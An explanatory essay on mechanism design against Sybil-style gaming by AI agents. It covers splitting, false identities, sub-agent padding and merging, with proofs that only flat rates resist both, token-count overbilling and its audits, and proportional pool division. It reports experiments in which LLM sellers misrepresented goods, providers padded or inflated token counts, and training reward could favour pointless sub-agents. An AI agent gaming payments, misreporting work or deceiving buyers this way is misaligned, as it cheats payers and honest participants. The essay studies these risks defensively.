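# Designing reward and payment rules that AI agents cannot game by splitting tasks or identities

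## How AI agents can split tasks, identities and outputs

Companies now pay AI agents for work, keep public scores of how well they do it, and train them on numerical rewards. All of these need a rule that turns work into a payment, and many such rules depend on the number of accounts, jobs, helpers or answers, which an agent can increase. Suppose a company offers $120 for labelling a set of images and divides it equally among the accounts that take part. Four agents, each working for a different person and using one account, earn $30 each. If one agent opens two more accounts and spreads the same labels over all three, the company divides the money by six and pays each account $20. The person behind the three accounts then collects $60 for the same labels, while the other three people lose $10 each.

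The agent could use more than three accounts. If *n* people take part and one of them uses *k* accounts, that person's share of a budget *B* rises from *B*/*n* to *kB*/(*n* + *k* − 1). With a thousand accounts, the agent would receive $119.64 of the $120. Economists have studied this as false-name manipulation since about 2000, and computer scientists call it the Sybil attack, after a 2002 paper by John Douceur.

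The payer is whoever puts up the money or points and sets the rule, which in the example is the company. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and repeat, which is how *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent creates or directs to do part of its work. An identity is a name or account that the payment rule treats as one participant. The owner is the person, firm or controlling agent that collects what all its identities and sub-agents earn.

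Agents, identities and owners rarely match one to one. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to repair a home internet connection, and ask whether that makes one agent or eighteen. Courts may need to answer that, but designers of payment rules mostly need only count owners, and if all eighteen send their earnings to one wallet, there is one owner. Arbel and colleagues separate "thin" identification, which ties an AI's actions to a human, from "thick" identification, which tells AIs apart. Preventing gaming by splitting is largely a matter of thin identification.

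### Four ways to split, and one way to merge

Splitting means presenting one owner's work, bid or contribution as several, under one identity or many. Copying means submitting the same or nearly the same output more than once. Between them they give an owner four things to try:

- Cutting a task into pieces. A payer who gives $2 for every bug report closed pays $2 for one repair, and $10 for the same repair filed as five reports. One account is enough for this.
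- Using several identities, as in the labelling example.
- Creating sub-agents. If a payer adds $1 for each agent that takes part in a job, an agent that could finish alone has a reason to bring in three helpers and hand them trivial errands.
- Submitting copies. A payer who buys survey answers at 50 cents each pays $5 for one answer in ten wordings.

The split gain is the owner's total payment after splitting or copying, minus its payment without it. In the labelling example it is $30.

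Owners tend to combine copying with false identities, because ten versions of one answer look less suspicious from ten accounts than from one. The two are still different problems. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, a 2026 paper on pooling reports from many agents, points out that identical reports can come from independent observations, while very different reports can be reworkings of a single observation. A payer who rejects every duplicate will therefore penalize some honest agents whose reports happen to match.

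Merging is the opposite manipulation, in which several owners present their work as one owner's. Suppose a payer adds a 10% bonus to any batch of more than 1,000 labels. Two owners with 600 labels each can submit all 1,200 under one name and share the bonus. Payers who favour large batches to discourage splitting can easily encourage merging by mistake.

### What a rule can promise

Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, describe a mechanism as a procedure that takes in what participants submit (bids, ratings, votes) and produces an outcome. The equal division of $120 is a mechanism that takes in labels and produces payments. Mechanism design is the search for good mechanisms. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) calls it game theory in reverse, because the designer starts with the outcome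 and looks for a game that leads to it.

A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a participant whatever the others do. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is dominant, because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do. A rule is strategy-proof if honest reporting is always a best choice for a participant with one identity. This auction is strategy-proof, but the more familiar kind, where winners pay their own bids, is not. Conitzer and Yokoo give the example of a bidder who values an item at $100, bids $70 in the hope of a bargain, and loses to someone who values it at $90 and bids $80.

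That outcome also wastes $10 of value, which is a failure of efficiency: the total value a rule achieves, compared with the best achievable. (In cooperative game theory "efficiency" means that payments add up to the whole value. Here that property goes under budget balance.)

Strategy-proofness does not stop someone from gaming a rule by using several identities. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) notes that classical mechanism design treats each reported identity as a separate strategic agent and states its guarantees for identities. A rule is false-name-proof if honest reporting under a single identity is always a best choice, even for someone who could use more. In computer science, such a rule is called Sybil-proof. Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof when each voter has one identity, because voting for the option one likes less never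 helps. But the rule is not false-name-proof. If one voter wants A and two want B, the first can win by voting under three identities.

Conitzer and Yokoo also describe a voting rule that prevents this manipulation. If every vote cast is for the same option, that option wins; otherwise a fair coin decides. Extra votes are useless because one dissenting vote is enough to force the coin toss. But if 100 voters want A and one wants B, A wins only half the time, and for two options no false-name-proof rule comes closer to majority voting. False-name-proof rules work somewhat better for auctions of bundles of goods, although Yokoo and two colleagues proved in 2004 that no such auction is always efficient.

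Two narrower properties concern the work itself. A rule is split-proof if no owner gains by splitting work, and merge-proof if no group of owners gains by merging it. A flat price per label has both properties. At three cents a label, 600 labels earn $18 in one batch or in sixty, and there is no bonus for owners to share if they merge their work. But owners can still profit by submitting copied labels unless the payer can tell a new label from an old one.

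A payment rule is strongly budget balanced if its payments add up to exactly the sum available, and weakly budget balanced if they never exceed it. The equal division always pays out $120, so it is strongly balanced. Paying a flat price until the $120 runs out is only weakly balanced, because it may pay out less.

Even when each person has only one identity, a payment rule cannot always be efficient, balance its budget, leave no one worse off for taking part, and make honesty optimal. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for trade between a buyer and a seller who each keep their valuation private. A designer who also wants false-name-proofness should expect to give up something more.

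### What changes with AI agents

In 2010 Conitzer and Yokoo listed the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people pass and programs fail, as one of the defences against mass registration. It slowed down scripts, though people could still open a few accounts by hand. A marketplace for AI agents cannot use a test that only humans pass.

An agent's capabilities can also be duplicated at almost no extra cost, as *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes, so protections that tie one account to one human body do not carry over to agents. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) stresses that computing power, time and verification remain scarce despite copying. This suggests that rules that pay for names will fail before rules that pay for verified work, because an extra name costs almost nothing while real work still costs something.

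Sub-agents are now commonly used, at least in software. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documentation describes named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board. In November 2026 Martin and colleagues, in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reported that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The practice was less common outside coding in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues, who consulted industry representatives, found that few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents. When sub-agents are used, the payer may be unable to know beforehand how many there will be. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm partly by whether the orchestrator, the agent in charge, creates its sub-agents while the task is running.

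One owner can also hold very many identities. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026, advertised 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, describes how the firm got into the site's database through a configuration error and found about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each. Anyone could register agents in a loop, with no limit on the rate.

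The average is not very reliable. Neowin reported that a single security researcher, testing the lack of limits, had created more than 400,000 accounts. If the total still included those accounts, everyone else averaged about 65. Moltbook also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how many agents people really run, but they show quite well how free registration can inflate a headcount.

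*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful count for ERC-8004, an open standard for registering agents and recording feedback about them on blockchains. It covers all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to May 2026. The top 1% of wallets held 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain. Part of this concentration has an innocent explanation, since some platforms register identities in bulk and then pass them on to users, and a wallet is only a rough proxy for an owner.

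### Division of labour, or splitting for pay

The thousand agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem also split a task, but this was not gaming, because Anthropic ran them on its own account and had no payer to bill for each agent. A reasonable test is whether the owner would still divide the work if the total payment stayed the same. If so, the split is division of labour, but it is manipulation if the extra pieces or helpers exist only because they increase the payment.

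A payer cannot determine from technical logs alone whether a copy of an agent counts as a separate supplier. Gurney and Morstatter built a small simulation in which sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning software carried out 64 route-planning tasks. They ran it under three sets of rules, which treated each copy as a new supplier with its own account, as licensed capacity belonging to the original provider, or as a successor that inherited some of the original's obligations. The technical record was identical in all three runs, but the first had 32 suppliers with accounts and the second had 16. A payer splitting a fixed sum equally among suppliers would therefore have divided it by a different number for the same work. The simulation does not model incentives, but it shows that the institution, rather than the technology, determines who counts as a participant.

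A designer probably does better to look for a rule under which splitting does not change the total than to ask why an owner split. Owners will then divide work when dividing it helps. Adding a penalty for every sub-agent would deter padding, but it would also reduce efficiency by deterring useful teamwork.

### Money, credit and training reward

Nearly all of the theory assumes that whoever controls a set of identities tries to maximise the total payment to those identities, minus their cost. The theory is the same whether the payment is in dollars, reputation points or training reward, but in practice the assumption fits some of these better than others.

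The assumption fits money best, because an owner can combine dollars from different accounts and spend the total. The payments are often tiny but numerous. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, studied 66 million transactions by AI agents over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in all, or about nine cents each on average. *AgentValve* (2026) reports more than 160 million agent payments in the year before June 2026 over x402, a protocol for paying inside an ordinary web request. The assumption could still fail if sub-agents pursued goals of their own, which Arbel and colleagues think likely enough to plan for. Under the definition above, a sub-agent that keeps its own earnings is another owner.

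Credit means a record attached to an agent, such as a rating, a rank or a named share in a result. A hundred identities with one good review each are worth less than one identity with a hundred, so an owner tends to sell under one identity and use the others as its reviewers or customers. ERC-8004 forbids an agent's registered owner to rate it, but the owner can still do so from a second wallet. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains studied. They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated false identities. An owner can also manipulate rankings by sales volume by buying from itself, losing only the fees.

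Training reward differs from the others in that nobody collects it. A developer computes a number for each attempt at a task, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the developer also runs all the agents and can inspect every step, false accounts are hardly a worry, but padding still is. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that the reward for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 included a term for working in parallel. With such a term, training may favour pointless sub-agents if they raise the score, even if no one planned it. In this setting, "maximises the total" describes what the training procedure pushes towards, and how far it gets depends on how long it runs and which behaviours the model happens to try.

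## Testing a fee for measured work

A designer can work out with arithmetic whether a rule rewards splitting, before any agent has worked under it. The split test takes one piece of work, holds its value to the payer fixed, and compares what the owner would earn by presenting it in different ways:

1. List the presentations open to the owner: a single job, several jobs from one account, several jobs from several accounts, a job with extra sub-agents, the same output submitted twice, or a joint submission with another owner.
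2. For each one, add up the payments to every identity that the owner controls. For a joint submission, add up the payments to both owners and compare them with what the two would earn separately.
3. Subtract any cost that the presentation adds, such as a filing charge.
4. Compare the totals. The rule passes if plain, separate submission earns at least as much as every alternative.

The equal division of $120 fails at once, since two extra accounts doubled the owner's pay. That calculation needed the number of other people taking part. Fees are easier to test, since the payment for a job depends only on the amount of work in it. (Where contributors share a fixed sum in proportion to their output, each payment again depends on everyone else's.)

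### Why only a flat rate passes

Let *f*(*x*) be the fee for a job that contains *x* units of measured output. An owner with *x* + *y* units can submit one job and earn *f*(*x* + *y*), or submit two and earn *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). Splitting therefore never pays if, for all positive *x* and *y*,

*f*(*x* + *y*) ≥ *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*).

If the inequality fails for some pair, an owner with that much work in total gains by splitting it. Checking two pieces is enough, because applying the inequality repeatedly covers any larger number. For three pieces, *f*(*x* + *y* + *z*) ≥ *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y* + *z*) ≥ *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) + *f*(*z*). There are 966,467 ways to divide 60 identical units into jobs, but only 900 pairs of job sizes that add up to 60 or less. The fee depends only on the size of each job, so it makes no difference whether the pieces come from one account or twenty.

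For merging, the inequality is reversed. Two owners with *x* and *y* units can submit everything under one name and divide *f*(*x* + *y*) between them. They gain nothing by doing this if *f*(*x* + *y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) for all positive *x* and *y*.

A fee that is split-proof and merge-proof must satisfy both conditions, so *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). This is Cauchy's functional equation. If the fee also never falls as output rises, the only solutions are flat rates, *f*(*x*) = *ax*, where *a* is the fee for one unit. To prove this, we first combine *n* jobs of size *x*, which gives *f*(*nx*) = *n f*(*x*), so the fee for *n* units is *an*. For a fraction *m*/*n*, combining *n* such jobs makes *m* units, so *n f*(*m*/*n*) = *am* and *f*(*m*/*n*) = *a*(*m*/*n*). Any other quantity *x* lies between two fractions *p* and *q*, and because the fee never falls, *ap* ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ *aq*.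 We can choose *p* and *q* as close to *x* as we like, so *f*(*x*) must equal *ax*.

If the output comes in whole units, such as labels or tickets, the first step of the proof is enough, and we can drop the assumption that the fee never falls. For divisible quantities, the assumption excludes bizarre solutions that no payer could write down.

### Fees that fail

Suppose a payer offers $100 per job to cover set-up, plus $2 per unit. An owner with 60 units earns $220 by doing them as one job, $720 by splitting them into six jobs of ten units, and $6,120 by splitting them into sixty jobs of one unit. Each extra job adds $100, whatever its size. Merging never pays under this fee, because two owners who combine their jobs lose one of the set-up payments.

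A fee of 10√*x* dollars has no fixed part, but it also rewards splitting. The first unit in a job earns $10 and the hundredth about 50 cents, so an owner earns more by dividing the work into smaller jobs. A hundred units earn $100 as one job and $200 as four jobs of 25. In general, dividing the work into *k* equal jobs multiplies the payment by √*k*. Any fee that starts at zero and pays less for each further unit also rewards splitting.

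A fee of *x*²/10 dollars reverses the incentive. A hundred units earn $1,000 as one job but only $100 as ten jobs of ten, so nobody would split. But two owners with 50 units each would gain by combining their work, because they earn $250 each separately and $1,000 in total as one job.

Some ordinary fees reward both splitting and merging jobs. If a payer rounds each job to the nearest hour, two 36-minute jobs earn two hours' pay, while a single 72-minute job earns only one. Two 24-minute jobs earn nothing, but would earn an hour's pay if the owners merged them. Rounding each account's monthly total instead would stop an owner from gaining by splitting jobs within an account, but not by spreading them over several accounts.

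### What a flat rate gives up

Flat rates per unit work poorly for jobs with fixed costs. If a job costs $100 to set up and $2 for each unit, a payer needs a flat rate of about $3.67 to cover the cost of 60 units. At that rate, a job of 600 units earns $2,200 against costs of $1,300, while a job of ten units earns $37 against costs of $120. Owners will turn down the small jobs, which is inefficient because some are worth doing. The payer could reimburse set-up costs separately, but would need evidence that each set-up was necessary. Otherwise owners could split one job into several and collect $100 for each.

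A payer with a flat rate cannot ask for a volume discount either. A seller that decides how to present the work can avoid any discount by selling in small lots. Flat rates also work poorly for tasks that are valuable only when complete. Half of a mathematical proof may be worth nothing to the payer, who would still owe half the money at a flat rate per lemma.

Payers who worry about only one of the two manipulations can relax the requirement. A payer might fear only splitting, because one owner with spare accounts can do it, whereas merging takes at least two owners who trust each other to share the proceeds. That payer can use any fee that satisfies the first inequality, including some that reward completion, such as $2 a unit plus $50 for every full 60 units in a job. The bonus has to repeat. If the payer gave the $50 only once per job of 60 units or more, an owner with 120 units would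 earn $290 for one job but $340 by splitting it into two.

The proof also treats *x* as a fact about the work, but in practice somebody has to count it. If an owner can make one unit look like two, for example by copying labels, the fee doubles under a flat rate.

### Charging for text by the token

Sellers of language models are in this position. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and providers usually charge a fixed price for each. In the split test's terms, the provider is the owner and the user is the payer. Because the price per token is fixed, a provider gains nothing by sending the same output in two messages. But the same text can be broken into tokens in more than one way.

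*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. The user gets the same word either way and cannot see how the model produced it.

A provider's profit is the price of the tokens it reports, minus the cost of generating the real ones and any cost of deciding what to report. Reporting extra tokens increases revenue without changing the cost of generation. Competition can strengthen the incentive to overreport. A provider that advertises a price 20% below its rival's and reports 25% more tokens earns the same amount per answer while appearing cheaper.

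One possible safeguard is to make providers disclose how probable each token was, so that users can challenge a sequence the model would hardly ever produce. Many providers already use top-p sampling, in which the model chooses only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. A reported token from outside this set would show that the report was false. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest tokenization of a text that passes this check is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

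A dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest plausible tokenization. Experiments tested a simple procedure that splits some tokens, checks whether the result is plausible, and reports the true count if it is not. They used models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families and 600 prompts from LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. With a small Llama model, the provider could overcharge by up to 11.2% when *p* was 0.99, 1.8% when it was 0.95, and 0.28% when it was 0.90. Checking plausibility uses some computing power, but cheating was still profitable over a wide range of profit margins.

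These figures are for a temperature of 1.3, which makes a model's output unusually varied. They describe what a provider could do rather than what any provider has done. They also assume disclosure, because a provider that discloses nothing can skip the plausibility check and keep splitting until every token is a single character.

### Charging by the character

The same paper works out which additive prices would remove the incentive, where the price of an answer is the sum of the prices of its tokens. If two token sequences spell the same text at different prices, the provider will prefer to report the more expensive one, so the price must depend on the text alone. In most systems single characters are also tokens, so "Damascus" must cost the same as its eight letters reported one by one, and the same goes for any other text. An additive price therefore removes the incentive if and only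 if it is a sum of fixed prices for characters. If every character has the same price, this is a flat rate per character.

This resembles the earlier result about fees, except that the provider cannot split the unit into smaller ones. A provider's expenses still depend on tokens, however, so its profit margin now varies from answer to answer. To keep the average margin about the same, Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest multiplying the old token price by the average number of tokens per character. For a model that averages one token for every four characters, $12 per million tokens becomes $3 per million characters.

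They tried this conversion on answers to 600 prompts in several languages. A provider of the small Llama model that had made a 20% margin under token pricing still made money on 92.4% of answers, and one that had made a 60% margin did so on 94.1%. The loss-making answers had few characters per token, as answers in languages other than English often do. Providers might respond by charging more for those languages or serving them less well. But a provider that found a way to divide text into fewer tokens could keep the savings.

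Under token pricing, the price of a text can change without any misreporting. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it kept the price per token the same but said that a new tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, would produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports outside measurements of up to 1.47 times, for technical documentation. The later Claude Sonnet 5 had the same list price as its predecessor, $3 per million input tokens, but counted about 30% more tokens for the same text, which the developer Simon Willison called "effectively a 30% price increase". A temporary introductory price of $2 more than offset the increase, because text that had cost $3 on the previous model then cost about $2.60.

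A higher token count per page does not necessarily make a whole job more expensive. Anthropic reported that, on its own coding test, Opus 4.7 used tokens more efficiently overall. Users could have checked this more easily if they had been charged by the character, because the new tokenizer would not have affected their bills.

Token counts can also vary by accident. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, found that models often produce the same text with different token sequences, particularly in languages other than English, so two users can pay different amounts for identical answers to the same prompt. Their remedy, canonical generation, restricts the model to the tokenization of each text used in its training, and had little effect on quality or speed in their experiments. Canonical generation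 should also make bills easier to check, since anyone with the tokenizer could recount the tokens in an answer. But as Artola Velasco and colleagues note, a provider could publish one tokenizer and use another.

### Auditing the count

Another approach keeps token pricing but audits the reported counts. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, propose a trusted auditor with access to the model's probabilities. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact text, and subtracts this estimate from the reported count. The difference, *E*, averages zero if the provider is honest.

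The auditor then keeps a running score, which starts at 1, and multiplies it by 1 + *λE* after each answer, where *λ* is a small positive number. An honest provider's score does not tend to rise, and the chance that it ever passes 20 is at most 5%. The score of a provider that pads its counts tends to grow exponentially. If *λ* is 0.07 and the provider adds one extra token per answer, the score would, without random variation, grow by 7% each time and pass 20 after 45 answers.

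In simulations, the auditor caught cheating providers within about 70 answers and flagged no honest provider in 150 audits of each model. The formula for detection time assumes that a provider misreports in the same way throughout. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a strategic provider could inflate its counts by 50.85% and still pass this audit, even when users could see the full text. They concluded that honest billing requires evidence the provider does not control.

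Agents make billing harder to check because one user request can set off many model calls, often through a broker that chooses the provider. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a broker that puts two copies of one genuine receipt on the bill and leaves out another receipt. An auditor who examines each receipt separately will find nothing wrong, and the total will match the listed charges.

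The TokenProv protocol has the parties sign a record whenever a call passes from one to the next. The auditor then requires exactly one receipt for every recorded call that a provider accepted. In tests with five models, the version that relies on signed receipts ran at 94.4% to 107.4% of normal throughput, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent queries. The auditor also compares the calls with limits the user signed in advance, so an agent cannot add a third call to a request that allows two, though a pointless call within the limit would still pass.

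A provider can still pad its answers when the counts are accurate, or when it charges per character. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five hidden ways for a provider to lengthen answers. On all four models tested, each method made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.88 percentage points. The bill would have risen about as much under character pricing as under token pricing.

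Chen and colleagues also designed an audit that needs only the answers, and it flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. They acknowledge that this does not prove deliberate padding, because they could not see how the services were set up. Differences between models may also explain part of the pattern, since all seven flagged services advertised recent GPT models, while none of the four that advertised the older GPT-4o mini was flagged. But these differences probably do not explain all of it, because services advertising the same recent model sometimes got different results.

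### Choosing a unit that the seller cannot multiply

The alternative to policing tokens is to charge for something else. GitHub went in the opposite direction with Copilot, its coding assistant, by switching from charging per request to charging per token. According to GitHub's *What changed with Copilot billing?*, until June 1, 2026 each interaction with a model cost one "premium request", multiplied by a factor that was higher for more powerful models. Customers could lower the count by merging questions. A programmer with ten questions would use ten requests by asking them separately, but only one by putting them all in a single message. GitHub (2026) said the switch was meant to align the price with actual usage. Token billing largely removes the customer's reason to merge questions, but it gives the seller a reason to prefer longer answers.

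A fee per closed ticket has the same weakness as the $2 bug reports if the agent can open tickets itself. It is more robust if only the payer can open them, because the agent then has no control over the number. Steps are a worse unit, as the payer rarely knows how many a job needed. (Developers who reward individual steps in training meet the same difficulty.)

Accepted outcomes are probably the best unit to pay for when the payer can define them in advance, for instance as tests that a program must pass. The payer pays once for each outcome, so extra messages, steps or helpers add to the owner's costs without increasing the payment. Acceptance then becomes the difficult part, because somebody has to check the results, the agent may go unpaid for failures that aren't its fault, and a dishonest payer could reject good work.

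*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) reports that several prominent AI providers are promoting outcome-based pricing. It warns that if a few sellers come to dominate the market, only buyers with enough bargaining power may be able to negotiate it.

Paying for results can also make an agent do too little. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses linear contracts, which in their usual form pay the agent a fixed share of the value it produces. The agent chooses a model and a number of tokens, and each additional token improves the result by less than the one before. Suppose *x* thousand tokens produce a result worth 100*x*/(1 + *x*) dollars and cost the agent $1 per thousand. The efficient choice is 9,000 tokens, for a result worth $90. An agent with a quarter share stops at 4,000, when the result is worth $80, because it pays the whole cost of further tokens and receives only a quarter of the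 benefit. Value net of token costs falls from $81 to $76. If the agent instead earned $2 per thousand tokens, it would profit from every token and have no reason to stop.

A fixed share of value passes the split test if the payer's valuations of the parts add up to its valuation of the whole. If a payer tends to value five small reports more than one long report with the same content, the owner can still gain by splitting.

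### Whether agents choose to split

Some firms will probably exploit a rule that pays for splitting. It is less clear whether a language-model agent would do so without instructions. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. No published experiment seems to have let language-model agents choose whether to split their work or open extra accounts when doing so pays more.

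The closest experiment is the simulated used-car market in *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026). Language models acted as twelve sellers and twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceptive owner controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and used all of them to advertise poor cars as good ones. With three identities, the owner took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, the owner took between 10% and 17%, depending on which model the buyers used. Extra identities therefore increased the owner's share, but each identity brought in less than 2% of revenue on average, compared with the 8.3% that an equal division among twelve sellers would give.

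The experiment does not show whether the owner would have chosen to use false identities, because Karten and colleagues assigned them at the start. A fixed rule replaced any identity whose reputation fell below 0.3 with a new one at 0.8. The false sellers also lied about their cars, so the results do not separate the effect of many accounts from the effect of fraud. The market also shrank, from roughly ten bids a round with three false sellers to six bids with nine false sellers.

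There is better evidence that agents will lie for profit. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. The sellers chose what quality to produce and what quality to advertise, and they misrepresented their goods when only buyers' ratings discouraged this. They did so less when they could back a claim with a deposit, which they would lose if the claim was successfully challenged. This makes it plausible that similar agents would split work for money, but the sellers did not have the option of opening another account.

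In a fairly simple direct experiment, researchers could give an agent 60 units of finished work and let it decide how many jobs to file and from how many accounts. An agent that maximised its payment would file 60 jobs under the fee of $100 a job plus $2 a unit, but only one under the fee of *x*²/10. At a flat $2 a unit, the number of jobs would not affect its pay, so any splitting would reflect habit or convenience and could serve as a baseline. The researchers should test agents that have only read about the fee separately from agents trained on the resulting payments, because a model might ignore a fee in its instructions and still learn to exploit it over thousands of attempts.

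## Dividing a fixed sum among contributors

In a pool, the payer commits a fixed sum, such as the $120 for labelling images, so any extra money one owner receives comes out of the others' shares. Dividing the $120 by accounts gave owners a reason to open false ones, so the obvious alternative is to divide it in proportion to work. If four owners submit 200 labels each, each receives $30. An owner who spreads 200 labels over three accounts still receives $30, because those accounts together submitted a quarter of the labels.

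A payer could divide a pool by work in many other ways, such as favouring small contributors or large ones. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) used Bitcoin as their case to work out which rules give contributors nothing to gain from either splitting or merging.

### Axioms from Bitcoin mining

Computers called miners add blocks of transactions to Bitcoin's ledger. Miners guess at the solution to a puzzle, and the first to find one adds the next block and collects a reward. A miner's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second, so its chance of winning equals its share of the total hash rate.

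An allocation rule takes the hash rates *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ of all the identities taking part and returns the expected reward of each, out of a total of 1. It has no information about owners. Chen and colleagues consider these properties:

- Non-negativity: no miner ever has to pay.
- Strong budget balance: the expected rewards add up to exactly 1.
- Symmetry: rewards depend on hash rates and ignore names.
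- Sybil-proofness: a miner cannot increase its total reward by replacing itself with several identities whose hash rates add up to its own or less.
- Weak collusion-proofness: if a group of miners merges into one identity and shares the reward in proportion to hash rates, at least one member is no better off.

The words "or less" in the definition of Sybil-proofness mean that a miner also cannot gain by holding back work. Weak collusion-proofness is a weaker form of merge-proofness because it rules out only mergers that benefit every member.

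Even so, Chen and colleagues proved that only the proportional rule, which pays each identity *h*ᵢ divided by the total, has all five properties.

### Why the other rules fail

A pool with contributions of 4, 3 and 1, eight units in all, illustrates the proof. It starts with a simpler pool in which eight identities contribute one unit each. By symmetry they all receive the same amount, and by budget balance each receives 1/8 of the sum.

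If a single identity that contributes 3 units replaces three of the eight, the rule must pay it exactly 3/8, which leaves 1/8 for each of the five single units. If the rule paid it more, three owners with one unit each could all gain by merging. If the rule paid it less, an owner with 3 units would split into three identities and collect 3/8. By the same reasoning, an identity with 4 units alongside four single units receives 4/8.

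In the original pool, the owner with 4 units could split them into single units, giving a pool of one 3 and five 1s. Each single unit earns 1/8 in that pool, so the rule must pay the owner 4/8 without splitting. If the owner with 3 units splits instead, the pool has one 4 and four 1s, and by the same reasoning the rule must pay that owner 3/8. The third owner gets the remaining 1/8. The same method works for larger pools, adding one large contributor at a time.

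Flat rates are the only fees that agents cannot game by splitting or merging. Under the same constraints, a fixed pool also pays a flat rate per unit, but the rate depends on how much everyone contributes.

A payer who needs only weak budget balance, and so may keep some of the money, has more choice. Chen and colleagues proved that this payer can still prevent mergers that benefit some members and harm none while multiplying everyone's proportional share by a factor between 0 and 1, as long as the factor depends only on the total contribution and never falls as the total rises. (If it fell, a lone contributor would earn more by withholding work.) One such rule pays $2 a unit until the total reaches 60 units, and divides $120 proportionally after that. This seems a sensible default, because the payer never has to pay $120 to a lone contributor who supplies one label.

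The stricter condition on merging is necessary. Without it, a payer could pay proportional shares unless one miner contributed more than half the total, in which case that miner would get its proportional share and the others would get nothing. With contributions of 5, 2 and 1, the payments would be 5/8, 0 and 0. If all three merged, the two small miners would gain but the large one would still get 5/8, so weak collusion-proofness does not exclude this rule.

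### Square roots and squares

A payer who worries about one dominant contributor might divide the pool in proportion to the square roots of contributions. One who wants to reward scale might use squares. Suppose two owners contribute 4 units each to a pool of $120, and the second uses a single identity. The first owner then earns:

| How the first owner presents 4 units | Proportional | Square roots | Squares |
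|---|---|---|---|
| One identity with 4 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Two identities with 2 each | $60 | $70.29 | $40 |
| Four identities with 1 each | $60 | $80 | $24 |

If each identity's weight is the square root of its contribution, splitting into four identities raises the owner's share from 1/2 to 2/3, because the four have a total weight of 4, compared with 2 for a single identity. If the weight is the square of the contribution, splitting into two lowers the share to 1/3, because the two have a total weight of 8, compared with 16 for the undivided contribution.

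The table also shows what happens when different owners merge. Under squares, two owners with 2 units each receive $40 between them, but $60 if they combine. One merger can then lead to another. With three owners of 4 units each, any two can raise their joint share from 67% to 80% by merging. This cuts the third owner's share from 33% to 20%, which gives that owner a reason to join them.

Both rules give each contribution a weight and divide the pool in proportion to the weights. An owner's share rises with the total weight of its identities, so splitting a contribution increases that share exactly when the weights of the pieces add up to more than the weight of the whole. A payer can therefore apply the earlier split test to the weights alone, without knowing what anyone else has contributed.

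### Creditors and estates

Economists had already studied proportional division in bankruptcy, where creditors claim more than the estate contains. The formal problem goes back to O'Neill's *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (1980). According to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026), O'Neill required that creditors neither gain nor lose by pooling their claims or by dividing a claim among new, possibly fictitious creditors. Proportional division is the only rule that meets this requirement together with symmetry and a few technical conditions.

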